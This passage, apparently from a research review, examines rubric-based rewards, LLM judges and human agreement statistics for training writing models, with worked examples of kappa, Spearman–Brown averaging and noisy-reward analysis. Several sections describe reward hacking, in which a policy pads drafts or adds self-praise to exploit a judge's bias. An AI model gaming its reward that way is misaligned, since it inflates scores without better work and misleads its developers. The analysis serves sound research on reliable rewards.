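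OpenRubrics trained the rubric writer and the judge separately. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Rubric-ARM, which trains them in turns. First the rubric writer stays fixed, and the judge gets a reward when its verdict matches the recorded preference. Then the judge stays fixed, and the rubric writer gets a reward when its rubric leads the judge to that preference. The judge goes first because results are erratic while the rubric writer is still trying out different rubrics. Alternating the training raised the average score from 70.1 to 74.8.

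Rubric-ARM compares answers in pairs, so it needs a reference answer to compute a reward for each of the policy's answers. The policy writes the reference answer without randomness and several other answers with it. The judge compares each of these with the reference answer twice, once in each order. An answer gets 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one, and 0 if it loses both.

A rubric writer trained in this way learns whatever criteria predict people's choices, including choices made for poor reasons. If annotators tended to pick longer answers, a criterion calling for thorough coverage would predict their choices well. Most of the benchmarks test chat or instruction following, so a high average is weak evidence of an ability to judge an article's structure or prose.

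### Rubrics for writing

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) draws its criteria from the writing request alone, with no sample article or reference answer. A language model first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that the request calls for. It then merges overlapping qualities, leaving 5 to 8, so that the reward doesn't count the same quality twice. Finally, it describes 5 to 8 levels of performance for each.

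Each quality has five to eight levels, and each level covers two points, so the maximum score for a quality is between 10 and 16. The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the sum of the maximum scores. A quality with eight levels therefore counts 1.6 times as much as one with five, although nobody decided that it was more important.

The policy reads the rubric before it writes, so the criteria are part of its instructions as well as its reward. Zhao and colleagues first trained the policy on 15,000 requests to imitate the best of five texts that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote for each. The policy then wrote eight drafts for each of about 4,000 more requests, and Qwen3-32B scored them. A second small model learned to write rubrics for new requests.

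Scoring sometimes fails, for example because the judge's output contains no usable numbers, and the draft then gets a fixed reward of 0.4. If the other seven drafts in the group scored 0.8, even a good draft would get an advantage of about −2.6, the strongest downward push possible in a group of eight. If the others were weak drafts that scored 0.3, the same failure would give the draft a positive advantage. The training method discards groups whose rewards are all equal, but one failed scoring can make the rewards differ and keep such a group in training.

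WritingBench has 1,000 writing requests, and its own trained judge scores each response from 0 to 1. The policy's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 for the 4-billion-parameter version and from 0.713 to 0.871 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The stages were tested separately on the smaller version.

| Rubrics used with the 4B model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725 | Not tested |
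| Written in one step | 0.719 | 0.766 |
| Written in three steps | 0.816 | 0.863 |

The three-step method produced more useful rubrics, but reinforcement learning contributed only 0.047 of the total gain of 0.182. The trained policies also received a rubric with every test request, unlike the untrained models, so part of the gain may come from better instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a large model that the researchers didn't train, improved its score from 0.796 to 0.864 when it revised its drafts using feedback based on the same kind of rubric.

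Four experts also scored the texts without knowing which model had written them. Their scores rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the small policy and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one. This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't appear only in one automatic judge's scores. But the experts had to use the benchmark's criteria and scale, so we can't infer from their scores which texts they would have chosen to read.

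Developers can drop an unusable verdict instead of making up a number for it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software that lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. Developers choose whether to leave that criterion out of the calculation or give it no credit or partial credit. The software also calls the judge separately for each criterion, so that a good impression of the prose is less likely to raise the mark for accuracy.

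Rao and Callison-Burch measured the accuracy of such verdicts on students' answers to university chemistry questions. Gemini-3-Flash matched the human graders on 78.0% of criteria, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. If its errors were independent, it would grade every criterion in a three-criterion rubric correctly about half the time.

The judge's accuracy varied with the kind of criterion. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations, it gave the expected verdict on factual accuracy 87% of the time. For graded qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the expected level only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was usually within one level. It recognised 70% of overly short answers but only 14% of overly long ones, a worrying weakness in a judge of writing. A language model had generated both the conversations and the expected verdicts, so these figures partly measure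 agreement between models.

When two judges assessed research reports against 931 expert-written criteria, they disagreed on about 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about lists of items or depth of detail. Breaking quality into criteria doesn't remove the need for judgement if one of the criteria is the quality of the analysis.

In their test closest to editorial work, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reviewed ten scientific papers, and Gemini-3-Flash scored the reviews on ten criteria. With a single vague line of instruction, the reviews averaged 0.47. Another model then read which criteria the reviews had failed and rewrote the instructions, which raised the average to 0.85, close to the 0.82 achieved with an expert's instructions. When the researchers repeated the test with new reviews and a different judge, the average rose from 0.58 to 0.74, compared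 with 0.78 for the expert's instructions. Only the instructions changed, not the model, so the experiment shows that verdicts on separate criteria are useful feedback but not that they are a good reward.

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on requests with many detailed conditions. Each request had about seven criteria written by experts. Judging the roughly 12,800 answers from fifty training steps cost about $12. The average score on 81 held-out requests rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. These gains are inflated because the researchers used the same 81 requests to pick the best of ten saved versions of the model. When a different judge scored new answers, the average gain was only 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

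## How is agreement between judges measured, and what does disagreement do to a reward?

When two editors read the same drafts and decide which are good enough to publish, the simplest measure of their agreement is *percent agreement*, the share of drafts on which their verdicts match. This can overstate how far lenient judges agree, because two editors who each accept 90% of drafts will agree on most of them even if they choose at random.

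*Cohen's kappa* allows for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement that chance would produce if each editor kept her acceptance rate but gave her verdicts at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 0 means the editors agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If both accept half of the drafts, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. If both accept 90%, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

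| | Each editor accepts 50% | Each editor accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 71 drafts | 165 drafts |
| Only one accepts | 58 drafts | 30 drafts |
| Both reject | 71 drafts | 5 drafts |
| Percent agreement | 71% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The lenient pair agree on more drafts but have the lower kappa, because most of their agreement is on acceptances that would be expected by chance. Each editor rejects 20 drafts, but they both reject only 5 of the same ones. If their verdicts were used as a reward, most drafts would get the same score, and the few differences would depend largely on which editor read the draft.

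A low kappa doesn't prove that the editors are careless. If each editor makes mistakes independently, and at the same rate on good and bad drafts, 85% agreement means that each is right about 92% of the time. Each editor in the other pair is right about 82% of the time. The lenient editors have the lower kappa because nearly all of their drafts deserve acceptance, so there are few real differences in quality between drafts for them to detect.

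Two sets of verdicts can therefore have similar percent agreement but different kappas. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, people and an LLM judge agreed on 86.7% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71. The lenient editors agreed almost as often, but the verdicts in *EUDAIMONIA* were more evenly split, so chance would have produced only about 54% agreement. Many researchers call a kappa of 0.71 "substantial" and one of 0.42 "moderate", following a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, but the scale does not account for how evenly the verdicts were split.

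Cohen's kappa compares two judges at a time. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of judges, including when some have skipped items, and *Tiny Moves* (2026) used it to compare two human annotators with an LLM judge partly for that reason. It measures disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole collection. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement. For ratings out of ten, they often square the difference, so a 4 and an 8 disagree sixteen times as much as a 7 and an 8. If the squared difference averages 2 for ratings of the same item and 8 for ratings picked at random, alpha is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

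The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) also suits marks. Marks vary because drafts differ and because editors mark the same draft differently, and the ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the drafts:

ICC = variance between drafts / (variance between drafts + variance of errors)

Some agreement measures count an editor's general strictness as error, and others ignore it. Group-relative training subtracts the group's average score, so strictness does no harm if the same editor marks every draft in the group. In that case, a measure that ignores strictness is more suitable.

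None of these statistics shows that the judges are right. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes an astronomy pilot in which people and language models labelled the same 90 entries. The people's labels had a kappa of only 0.17. Two leading models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 entries (kappa 0.60), and every pair of models agreed more closely than any model agreed with a person. We can't tell from this agreement whether the models detected something that the people missed or share the same tendencies.

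### What averaging can achieve

If one editor's marks are unreliable, developers can average several. When the editors' errors are independent, averaging k of them divides the error variance by k and leaves the variance between drafts unchanged. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, R_k, from the reliability of a single rater, R:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Suppose the reliability of one editor's marks, R, is 0.34, so that about a third of the variation in those marks comes from differences between the drafts. Averaging the marks of three editors raises the reliability to 0.61, and averaging eight raises it to 0.80. Each added editor raises it by less than the one before.

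Reliability also limits how closely a mark can follow true quality. If a mark is true quality plus independent error, its correlation with true quality is the square root of its reliability, which is 0.58 for one editor and 0.90 for eight. A reward built on a single editor's marks can't be expected to exceed a correlation of 0.58 with true quality on the drafts she has marked, however carefully developers process them.

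"True quality" here means the average mark that an unlimited number of similar editors would give. If the editors all prefer long articles, that preference raises their agreement, and the formula counts it as part of true quality. Suppose that this preference, unrelated to how good the articles are, accounts for 0.10 of the 0.34.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Correlation with quality, no shared bias | Correlation with quality, shared taste for length |
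|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

With enough raters the marks become perfectly reliable, but their correlation with quality stops at 0.84.

The Spearman–Brown formula also explains why published reliabilities can be hard to compare. The average correlation between pairs of judges can be much lower than the reliability of the judges' averaged ratings. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.158, but the formula puts the reliability of their average at about 0.75. The same experts can therefore look very poor or respectable depending on which figure is reported. The difference is trivial when judges agree closely. Nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026)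 had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the ICC for their averaged ratings was 0.996, as the formula predicts.

That study also found that an LLM judge agreed with the experts' average far better than the experts agreed with one another. This is weaker evidence for the judge than it seems, because an average of sixteen people contains much less error than any one person's ratings. Another ordinary expert should also correlate with that average at more than twice the 0.158 found between individual experts. A fairer test would leave out each expert in turn and compare how well that expert and the judge match the average of the other fifteen.

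Averaging language models brings smaller gains, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then k judges are worth only this many independent ones:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten openly available models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

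Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes on the same pair can change a study's conclusion. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of texts. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, which is below the threshold.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

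Researchers often treat human agreement as the best score a model could get. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts who compared pairs of research reports chose the same one 71.4% of the time. The researchers call this figure a practical upper bound for any model trained on the experts' choices.

The claim seems obvious, but it confuses matching a fallible person with being right. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that every expert picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

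p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714

The solution is p = 0.83. A perfect judge would match an expert whenever the expert was right, so on 83% of pairs. Lv and colleagues used the majority vote of three experts as the correct answer, and a majority is right more often than one person:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

Under these assumptions, a perfect judge could score 92%. The model that Lv and colleagues trained scored 65.7%, about 26 points lower. If the ceiling were 71.4%, the gap would be only about 6 points.

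Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. In a large set of simulations, their models could exceed the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators were noisy. They also cite earlier evidence that many real systems had done so.

The main assumption in this calculation is that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 43% of the pairs have an obvious winner, which every expert picks, and that the other 57% are so close that each expert picks at random. The experts would again agree about 71.4% of the time, but human agreement would now be a ceiling, because even a perfect judge could not predict the random picks and so would match one expert, or a majority of three, only 71.4% of the time.

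The experts' rate of agreement could mean that every pair is equally hard to judge, or that some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses. Using three experts per pair can't show which is true, because with two possible verdicts the rate of agreement determines the share of unanimous pairs, which is 57% in both cases. Using five would help, since they should all agree on about 39% of pairs in the first case and about 46% in the second.

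Real items probably fall somewhere in between. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the responses. An LLM judge's rate of matching the most common label depended heavily on how much the people agreed, so some items were harder than others. The experts may also differ in skill, which would change both the 83% and the 92%.

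The calculation also assumes that every pair has a right answer. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that researchers usually treat differences between annotators as noise when they may reflect subjectivity or several acceptable answers. An engineer and a school pupil who prefer different articles on tidal power may both be right. To separate such differences from carelessness, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimate how consistently each annotator judges the same item. An editor who changes her verdict when she rereads a pair has made at least one random error, but more readings won't resolve a disagreement between two editors who each stick to their own verdict.

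If the experts all favour longer reports, they will agree more often without being right more often. A model that has learned to favour length will then match their choices on some pairs where a perfect judge wouldn't, and it could even score higher than the perfect judge. Accuracy against human labels can therefore overstate a model's true accuracy when the model shares the labellers' errors. If the errors are independent, it tends to understate a good judge's true accuracy, and *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses labels combined from several people to derive a lower bound on that true accuracy.

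### Reliability within a training group

Reliability depends on both the judge and the texts being judged. Suppose developers test an editor on drafts that range from excellent to unreadable. If the drafts' true quality has a variance of 1 and the editor's errors have a variance of 0.5, her reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

In group-relative training, the same editor compares drafts that one policy has written for one request. The drafts are likely to have similar strengths and the same faults, so the variance in their true quality might be only 0.1. Her errors still have a variance of 0.5, so her reliability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17.

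If quality and errors are normally distributed, the editor gives the better of two drafts the higher mark about 80% of the time in the varied collection, but only 63% of the time in the group. The developers would need to average the marks of ten editors with independent errors to restore a reliability of 0.67.

GRPO subtracts the group's average mark from each draft's mark and divides the result by the standard deviation. If eight drafts are equally good, every difference between their marks is error, but the division scales those differences to the usual size, so training changes the policy as much as if they were real. Versions that only subtract the average change the policy less when the marks are close together, though still in a random direction.

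High agreement on a varied test set is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be reliable in training. Tests on closely matched texts are more informative, even though their results look worse. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, so some of their experts' disagreement probably comes from how similar the reports were. Similarly, in the managerial study, people and the LLM judge both gave marks near the top of the scale, which left little variation to rank.

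### Random and systematic error

What disagreement does to training depends on the kind of error behind it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error. If a judge adds or removes a few points at random, a draft with a clear opening is as likely to gain points as to lose them. Over thousands of drafts these errors roughly cancel, so the policy still moves towards better writing, though less directly.

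Bias is systematic error, which averaging can't remove. If a judge adds five points whenever an article praises its own thoroughness, training on its scores makes self-praise more common, and the scores rise without any improvement in the writing. Wang, Hao and colleagues call it reward hacking when the average bias grows while true quality stays level or falls.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on features of the answer, such as a particular word. A policy can learn to exploit only the systematic kind, for example by using that word. In their arithmetic experiments, moderate random error mostly delayed learning, while some systematic errors stopped it early or reversed it.

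In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found a similar pattern across 58 studies of faulty rewards. The harm an error did depended less on how often it occurred than on whether the policy could discover and repeat it. The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, since most of the tasks were mathematical and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

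### Pass or fail

The effect of random error is easiest to calculate when the judge only passes or fails each draft. Suppose that she wrongly passes a share a of the bad drafts and wrongly fails a share b of the good ones. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, a good draft gets 1 − b on average and a bad one gets a. The difference is:

J = 1 − a − b

Good drafts earn a higher expected reward than bad ones as long as a judge's two error rates, the share of bad drafts she passes and the share of good drafts she fails, sum to less than one. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0. If she passes 20% of bad drafts and fails 30% of good ones, bad drafts earn 0.2 on average and good drafts earn 0.7. If the rates sum to exactly one, her verdicts contain no information about quality, and if they sum to more than one, training favours the bad drafts.

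Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified model of GRPO training. In this model, the sign of J determines whether the policy improves, and the size of J affects only the speed. With J = 0.5, as in the example, learning takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge.

The delay can be longer when good drafts are rare, because wrongly passed drafts then add a lot to the spread of the rewards, and GRPO divides by that spread. If half of the drafts are good, the errors in the example reduce the gap between the average advantages of good and bad drafts to half of what a perfect judge would produce. If only 5% are good, the errors reduce it to about a quarter.

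Noise in the reward can also change where training ends. Many developers penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting version. Noise weakens the reward's effect but not the penalty's, so the two balance closer to the starting version, and more training steps don't make up the difference. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with such a penalty a noisy reward leads to a strictly worse final policy, although still a better one than at the start.

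If the developers know both error rates, they can correct the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does this by subtracting a and dividing by J:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Good drafts then average 1 and bad ones average 0, as they would with a perfect judge, but individual verdicts are as unreliable as before. The correction has to come after the group's rewards are standardised because, as Gupta and Joshi note, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it.

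This assumes that every bad draft has the same chance of being wrongly passed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the noise in real training data as often systematic and ambiguous. Errors also tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi report an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for a checking program's failures across eight answers to the same question, although question difficulty may explain part of this.

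An average error rate can mislead. For example, a judge might pass 70% of good drafts, 5% of short bad drafts and 75% of long bad drafts. At the start of training only one bad draft in five is long, so she wrongly passes 19% of bad drafts overall. She also wrongly fails 30% of good drafts, so the two error rates sum to 0.49 and J is 0.51, well above zero. But a long bad draft is more likely to pass than a good one, so the policy can raise its reward by padding its bad drafts. Once all of them are long, the error rates sum to 1.05 and training favours bad drafts over good ones.

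Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they compared two faulty checkers of arithmetic. One accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and the other accepted errors in only one of those directions. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but policies trained with it ended up worse.

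## How far do people agree about quality and usefulness?

People usually agree about writing more often than they would by chance. Published kappas, for which zero means chance-level agreement, range from slightly below zero to above 0.7, and both extremes come from people judging text written by language models. To interpret a kappa, we need to know what the raters read, what question they answered and how many of the same texts they rated.

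### Student essays

In the best-known early study, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 readers sorted 300 essays by first-year college students into nine piles by general merit. The readers came from six occupations and included English teachers, editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers gave them no criteria. Across the 53 readers, about a third of the essays landed in all nine piles, and every essay landed in at least five. The median correlation between two readers' ratings was 0.31.

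The spread of grades across the piles reflects the same level of disagreement as the correlation, though it sounds more alarming. An essay with 53 readers has 53 chances of getting an unusual grade, so its grades will cover most of the scale even if the readers agree a fair amount. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all 53 grades would have a reliability of about 0.96. The average grades from another 53 readers in the same occupations would therefore put the essays in nearly the same order, although any one reader's grades would be a poor guide to that order.

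### Manuscripts and grant proposals

Academic reviewers do not agree much better, even though they know their subject and usually have a form to fill in. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 70 measurements of agreement from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers each recommend half of the manuscripts they read, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

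The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, the value used earlier to show the effect of averaging several editors. It is higher than the mean kappa partly because plain kappa counts "accept" against "minor revision" as a full disagreement, while the intraclass correlation counts it as a small one. Bornmann and colleagues also found that studies with more manuscripts tended to report lower agreement, so some of the higher figures in this literature may be partly due to small samples.

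Reviewers of grant proposals seem to agree even less. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 in the sciences and about 0.23 in medical research. At a reliability of 0.21, a funder would need about 15 independent reviewers per proposal to reach a combined reliability of 0.80. The paper also cites two studies that found higher agreement. One, which modelled some of the complexities of a multi-stage process, estimated single-reviewer reliability at 0.80.

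*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* disputes the usual conclusion that reviewers agree little. Reviewers at this German journal recommended revision more often than rejection or straight acceptance, and they agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection. The study argues that Cohen's kappa is the wrong statistic for such data and that other versions of kappa make peer review look more reliable. The objection has some merit, because kappa is lower when most verdicts are the same, but such verdicts also give a model in training little to learn from.

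NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested the consistency of its own decisions. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Random decisions at that rate would have differed on about 39%, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.33. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalysed the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* and concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

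By 2021 the conference was more than five times as large. The organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the two committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, estimate that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review process again.

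A committee's decision should be more reliable than one reviewer's recommendation because it draws on several reviews and a discussion, and the NeurIPS kappas are about twice the average for journals. But the NeurIPS committees agreed mainly on which papers to reject, while the medical journal's reviewers agreed mainly on which to accept. Whether acceptances or rejections are more trustworthy as training labels therefore depends on the venue.

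### Stories and arguments

Measured agreement is mostly higher for fiction than for science. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024) had ten creative-writing experts judge 48 short stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 by language models. Three experts read each story and applied 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending felt natural and earned, whether the story was free of clichés, and whether it had a meaning below the surface.

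The experts' average kappa on the individual tests was 0.41. They agreed more on how many of the 14 tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. Adding up 14 verdicts cancels some of their random error, so a rubric's total score can be fairly reliable even if its individual criteria are not.

The choice of stories also helped the experts agree. The *New Yorker* stories passed about 85% of the tests, while the models' stories passed 9% to 30%, depending on the model. Experts who could only tell professional fiction from machine fiction would still have agreed about many of the totals. A reward has to tell apart stories written by the same model, which is much harder.

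Motwani and colleagues had three professional annotators compare 500 pairs of stories, each with one story by a small trained model and one by its untrained version. Any two annotators agreed on which story was better overall in 76.8% to 84.8% of comparisons, depending on which two, and all three agreed in 70.8%. If they had chosen at random, all three would have agreed in about 25%.

The annotators agreed in roughly 80% of comparisons, but kappa was only 0.548 because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement was about 58%, since the annotators preferred the trained model's story in 70.5% of comparisons. If they had preferred each model's stories equally often, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.61.

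Raters seem to disagree more when they mark stories out of five than when they choose between two stories. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, by Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), three people rated 100 stories on craft, structure, originality, suitability to the genre, and characterisation. Models wrote half of the stories from instructions given all at once and the other half from instructions given in pieces over several turns. Singh and colleagues report substantial variation between the raters' marks.

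Their average marks still showed clear differences. Stories written from complete instructions scored 0.53 points higher for structure and coherence and 0.46 higher for craft. The difference for originality was only 0.19 points, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. Errors in individual marks average out over 50 pairs, so noisy marks can be good enough to compare two ways of producing stories, but they are much less useful for deciding which of two particular stories should get the higher reward.

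For arguments, the most detailed study is *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, by Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017). Three experts rated about 300 short arguments from online debates as low, medium or high on 15 qualities. These included the relevance of the premises, clarity, emotional appeal, and whether the argument dealt adequately with expected objections.

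The two experts who agreed best had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.5 for overall quality, but only slightly above 0.25 for emotional appeal and for dealing with objections. Even this pair agreed much more about whether an argument was good than about some of the qualities that supposedly made it good. A rubric built from all 15 qualities would include several criteria on which one expert's rating does little to predict another's.

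### Research reports

Lv and colleagues recruited 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to make the judgements behind the 71.4% agreement discussed earlier as a possible ceiling. The experts saw two long research reports on the same question and chose the one they preferred overall, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and the researchers rotated who judged together.

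All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444).

Agreement also depended on the subject. The last column below shows each kappa as percent agreement, assuming the experts chose the first and second report equally often.

| Subject of the report | Kappa | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
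| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| All subjects | 0.428 | 71% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

Lv and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily readers can verify claims in each subject. That is plausible, because a wrong statement about a statute gives every expert the same reason to mark a report down. But the difference between law and the arts is only about eight pairs in a hundred. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere, since the grant reviewers in the humanities and social sciences agreed slightly more than those in the sciences.

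Using the same data, the researchers trained a model to write a rubric for each question, and a language model then scored both reports with it. On held-out pairs, the report that most of the experts had preferred got the higher score 65.68% of the time. With a general human-written rubric for all questions, the figure was 48.78%, no better than guessing. GPT-5, choosing without a rubric, agreed with the majority on about 60% of pairs.

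The rubric generator's 65.68% agreement with the expert majority can be compared with how often a fourth expert would agree with it. That rate depends on which of the two earlier explanations of the experts' disagreement is right. If every pair is equally hard, a fourth expert should match the majority of the other three on about 78% of pairs. If some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, the figure is about 71%. The rubric generator therefore falls somewhere between 6 and 12 points short of another expert.

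### Assistant answers

People comparing chatbot answers are usually asked which one is more helpful or better overall. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked this on a large scale in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to rank answers and, when collecting the training data, told them to put helpfulness to the user first. The contractors whose rankings trained the reward model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

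Ouyang and colleagues chose these contractors with a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers. Members of a second group, who had not taken the test and contributed no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The screening therefore did not produce unusually high agreement, though it may have improved the labels in other ways.

Agreement is similar or higher in later public collections of judgements, depending on how it is calculated. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers to 80 challenging sets of questions. Two people agreed 81% of the time when both had picked a winner, but this figure leaves out many of the hard cases because it excludes ties. When ties counted as a third verdict, agreement fell to 63%. Chance agreement also fell,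 from 50% to about 33%, but the drop shows that people often disagree about whether the answers differ enough to pick a winner.

*HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), is an open collection of answers that several annotators rated for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Their agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, was about 0.79. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it tends to be higher than plain kappa when ratings differ by only a point. The researchers also dropped answers on which the annotators differed widely, which makes sense for a training set but makes 0.79 too high as an estimate of agreement on all answers.

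### Why the kappas run from −0.17 to 0.71

The lowest figure, a kappa of −0.167 for quality, comes from *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), which tested a method for making a model's stories more varied. Three students with a background in language technology judged stories written for the same 14 prompts. For each prompt, they compared five very short stories from the modified model with five from the ordinary version, and chose the better set for diversity, for quality and for overall creativity. Their kappa was 0.720 for creativity and 0.417 for diversity.

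A negative kappa means that two people agreed less often than chance would predict. If each chooses the two systems equally often, chance predicts agreement on 7 of the 14 prompts, which gives a kappa of 0. Agreeing on 6 gives −0.14, and agreeing on 12 gives 0.71. It would be odd if people had opposite ideas of quality, and a negative kappa on 14 prompts need not mean that they do, since two people tossing coins would get one about 40% of the time.

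Sahu and colleagues also suspect the small sample, and they left quality out of their human comparison. But the high kappa for creativity comes from the same 14 prompts. For a single pair of annotators, a rough 95% interval would run from about 0.35 to 1, so the annotators may have agreed about creativity no better than the experts in other studies did.

The highest of the kappas for quality, 0.71, comes from *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models plan, draft and revise. Thirty-six hired raters with training in writing scored 1,800 texts from 1 to 5, with two raters for each text. The texts were nine models' responses to each of 200 requests, which included filling a gap in an article, revising a draft and writing a complete piece. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87.

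The agreement is partly due to large differences in quality between the texts, since people easily agree that a rambling, repetitive text is worse than a competent one. The models in the study ranged from small open ones to leading commercial systems, and an LLM judge gave the weakest an average of 3.5 out of 10 for complete pieces and the strongest 7.7.

The correlation would fall from 0.87 to about 0.40 if the same people, making errors of the same size, scored texts with a tenth of the variance in true quality. Lv and colleagues were closer to that situation because they kept only the two best reports for each question.

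The same reasoning may explain some of the gap between agreement on creativity and agreement on quality in *CreativeInstruct*. The method aimed to make stories more varied while keeping their quality about the same. The ordinary model often opened its stories for one prompt with nearly identical sentences, which annotators would easily notice. If the two models were about equally good, annotators had little difference in quality to agree about.

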